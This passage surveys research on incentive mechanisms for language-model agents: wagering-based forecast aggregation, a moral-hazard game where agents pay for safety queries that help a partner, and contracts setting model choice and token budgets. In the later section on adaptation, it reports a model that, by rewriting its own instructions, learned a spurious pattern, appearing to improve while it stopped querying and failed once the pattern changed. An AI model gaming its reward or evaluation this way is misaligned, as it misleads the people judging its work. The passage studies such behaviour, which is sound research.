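Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, had language models place stakes on their forecasts and used the stakes as weights. Under the bet behind WSU, anyone who expects to beat the average should stake as much as possible, and anyone who doesn't should stake nothing. The stakes therefore say little about how large an advantage each expert expects. Luo and colleagues change the net payment to

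stake × (own score − baseline set by the other experts − c × stake)

where c is a constant. An expert who expects to beat the baseline by A now does best to stake A/(2c). With c = 0.5, someone who expects an advantage of 0.1 stakes 0.1, and someone who expects 0.2 stakes twice as much. Honesty stays optimal because an expert's report doesn't affect the baseline. The organiser may lose money, but the designer can limit the loss by raising c.

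The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers took each forecast directly from the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers. They left the models unchanged and trained only a small network for each one to turn the model's internal state into a stake.

In one test, four copies of a medical model answered biomedical questions, and one copy, chosen at random each time, received the relevant research abstract. Weighting the copies equally gave 71.7% accuracy, weights based on the models' confidence gave 79.2%, and the learned stakes gave 87.0%. A central system with access to every copy's internal state reached 87.8%.

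Confidence was a much worse guide in a synthetic forecasting task where useful evidence usually made the informed copy less certain. Confidence weighting always gave that copy the lowest weight, while the learned stakes always gave it the highest. The stakes did worse in larger groups. Their error rose from 2.2 with four copies to 12.6 with twelve, while the central system's rose from 1.3 to 1.8.

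With four different models and no private evidence, the stakes roughly matched the best single model on a general-knowledge test (86.8% against 87.2%). On medical exam questions, the stakes did slightly better than the best single model (81.2% against 79.8%).

This experiment tests the weighting but not honesty or effort. The models could not misreport, because the researchers read their probabilities directly, and no model could choose to do more research. The claim that the mechanism is truthful therefore depends on the proof. The researchers also trained each network to predict the stake that was best in hindsight. The result shows that a model's internal state helps predict when it will outperform the others, but not that a model would choose such stakes without that training.

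### Costly information that helps someone else

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies effort. In the basic game, each of two agents must choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, by paying for a query and giving up a small task of its own. The partner can then post a warning. An agent therefore pays for the query mainly for the other agent's benefit.

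An agent's own task is worth 0.35, and a correct final choice adds 0.15. The pair also earns a team reward when both agents choose correctly. If both query and use the warnings properly, each gets 0.65 minus the query cost, so querying is better for the pair when it costs less than 0.30. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol queried 98.9% of the time when the query cost was 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40.

A stricter version isolates the private incentive. A scripted partner makes the team succeed if the tested model queries and fail if it doesn't. The model receives a share α of a team reward worth 1. Since querying costs k and gives up the task worth 0.35, it pays the model to query only if

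α > 0.35 + k

With a query cost of 0.10, the model needs at least 45% of the team reward to break even. Malenfant varied the share at nine query costs, with 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched close to the predicted share:

| Model | Average error in the switching share | Queries at a private loss of 0.05 | Queries at break-even | Queries at a private gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
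| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The switching share doesn't fully describe Opus's behavior. Opus queried in 46.3% of all cases where querying meant a private loss, so it must have queried more often when the loss was larger than 0.05. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, queried in 97.9% of those cases. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and some of their written explanations mentioned the loss but gave priority to the other agent's safety.

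Fable behaved very differently in the basic game, where it queried only 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15. A designer can't assume that a model that puts in effort in one setting will do so in another, even when the tasks look alike.

Like forecasting research, Malenfant's query is costly and useful to others, but it is simpler because it reveals the hidden fact with certainty. A pollster who doubles the sample gets only a somewhat better estimate, which may still be wrong.

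### Choosing a model and a token budget

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) reports experiments in which effort varies in finer steps. A worker answers questions with a cheap language model or a more capable, expensive one, and decides how many tokens (small units of text) the model may generate. The client sees only the accuracy of the answers and pays the worker a share α of the answers' value. The worker pays for the tokens.

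Accuracy rises quickly with the first useful tokens and then levels off. Sreenivas and Larson fitted a curve of this kind to each model's results and derived the best budget from it:

tokens = b + (1/k) × ln(αMk/c)

Here b is the number of tokens the model uses before it produces any correct answers, M is its maximum accuracy, k is how quickly it approaches that maximum, and c is the cost per token. For the larger of two Llama models on maths problems, raising the share from 50% to 100% increases the best budget from about 657 to 804 tokens. Predicted accuracy rises only from 73.5% to 77.8%, so the client would keep nothing in exchange for a gain of about four percentage points.

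The formula also predicts that the worker should switch to the larger model at a share of 0.367 for this pair. A bandit algorithm that learned from its profits over 2,000 rounds switched at 0.409. Most of the other learned switching points were within 10–15% of the predictions. A second bandit algorithm, acting as the client, learned to offer a share close to the theoretical best.

Real language models produced the answers in these tests, but the budgets were chosen by algorithms designed only to seek profit. Sreenivas and Larson therefore also had three larger language models choose the budgets for 220 rounds each. Each prompt gave the current contract, the costs and the results of the last 20 rounds. All three models chose the expensive option more often as their share rose, although two of them chose it too often below the switching point. All three also bought fewer tokens than the formula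 recommends, so a client who relied on the formula would have got less work than it predicted.

### How far instructions and training explain the behaviour

In the live tests of reporting and effort, the reward was mostly a description in a prompt. The models received no money and had nothing much like a pollster's concern for future business. Sreenivas and Larson called the model an "economically optimal routing agent" in their prompt and told it to maximise a stated profit formula. The results therefore partly measure how well a model follows an instruction to pursue profit. They are useful to someone whose forecasters will be language models with similar instructions, but they are weak evidence about people.

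The instructions don't fully explain the models' choices, because Fable and Opus often queried even when they had correctly calculated that they would lose by it. The stated payoff can't explain those queries. Training may have given the models a tendency to protect others, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the task's safety theme.

Malenfant also tested how models adapt to a reward. In one method, a model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions based on its scores. With one model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the unsafe option always had the highest advertised value, so it no longer needed to query for that information.

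When Malenfant kept the new instructions but removed that pattern, team success fell to 12.5%, and it fell to zero when the pattern was reversed. With its original instructions, the same model succeeded 89.1% of the time with the pattern removed and 100% with it reversed. A learner that checked only accuracy during the first test would have rated the model as improved.

Counting queries alone can also mislead. Imitation training raised the query rate of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 0.4% to 74.5%, but the team succeeded in only 0.7% of games because the information rarely reached the other agent. Malenfant's own training method compares cases that look identical but have different hidden facts, and rewards a query only if it improves the result in all of them. Five models trained this way kept querying when the pattern changed, although the smaller ones still often failed to use what they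 had learned.

### A short test procedure

A designer can measure reporting and effort separately with the following steps:

1. Choose questions whose answers the forecasters don't know, and give them fixed evidence. Record their beliefs before mentioning any reward.
2. Ask for the same forecasts again without a reward, to measure ordinary variation.
3. Ask again under each reward rule, changing nothing else. The report shift is the difference from the answers in step 2.
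4. In separate trials, let forecasters buy more evidence at a stated price. Keep the scoring rule the same, vary the size of the reward, and count what they buy. Ask for their new beliefs in neutral wording.
5. Repeat the trials after changing any pattern that could reveal the answer without research.

Under quadratic loss, the losses from false reports and low effort add together. If beliefs are accurate on average, a false report adds the square of its distance from the belief to the expected loss, and too little effort raises the expected loss of the belief itself. The practice coin is a convenient task for step 4 because the best number of flips is known for every payment. A forecaster who makes two flips instead of eleven adds about 0.029 to the expected loss, while one who shifts every report by 0.05 adds only 0.0025, so a test that measured only honesty would miss the larger problem.

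Smaller expected shifts take more queries to measure. With 200 queries, Zhou and colleagues measured the shift under the Brier score to within about 0.018. In the earlier three-expert example, multiplicative weights rewards a shift of 0.008. Measuring that to within 0.004 would take roughly 4,000 queries if the answers varied as much. A live test of ordinary size can reveal a hard cut-off, but it is unlikely to distinguish WSU from multiplicative weights.
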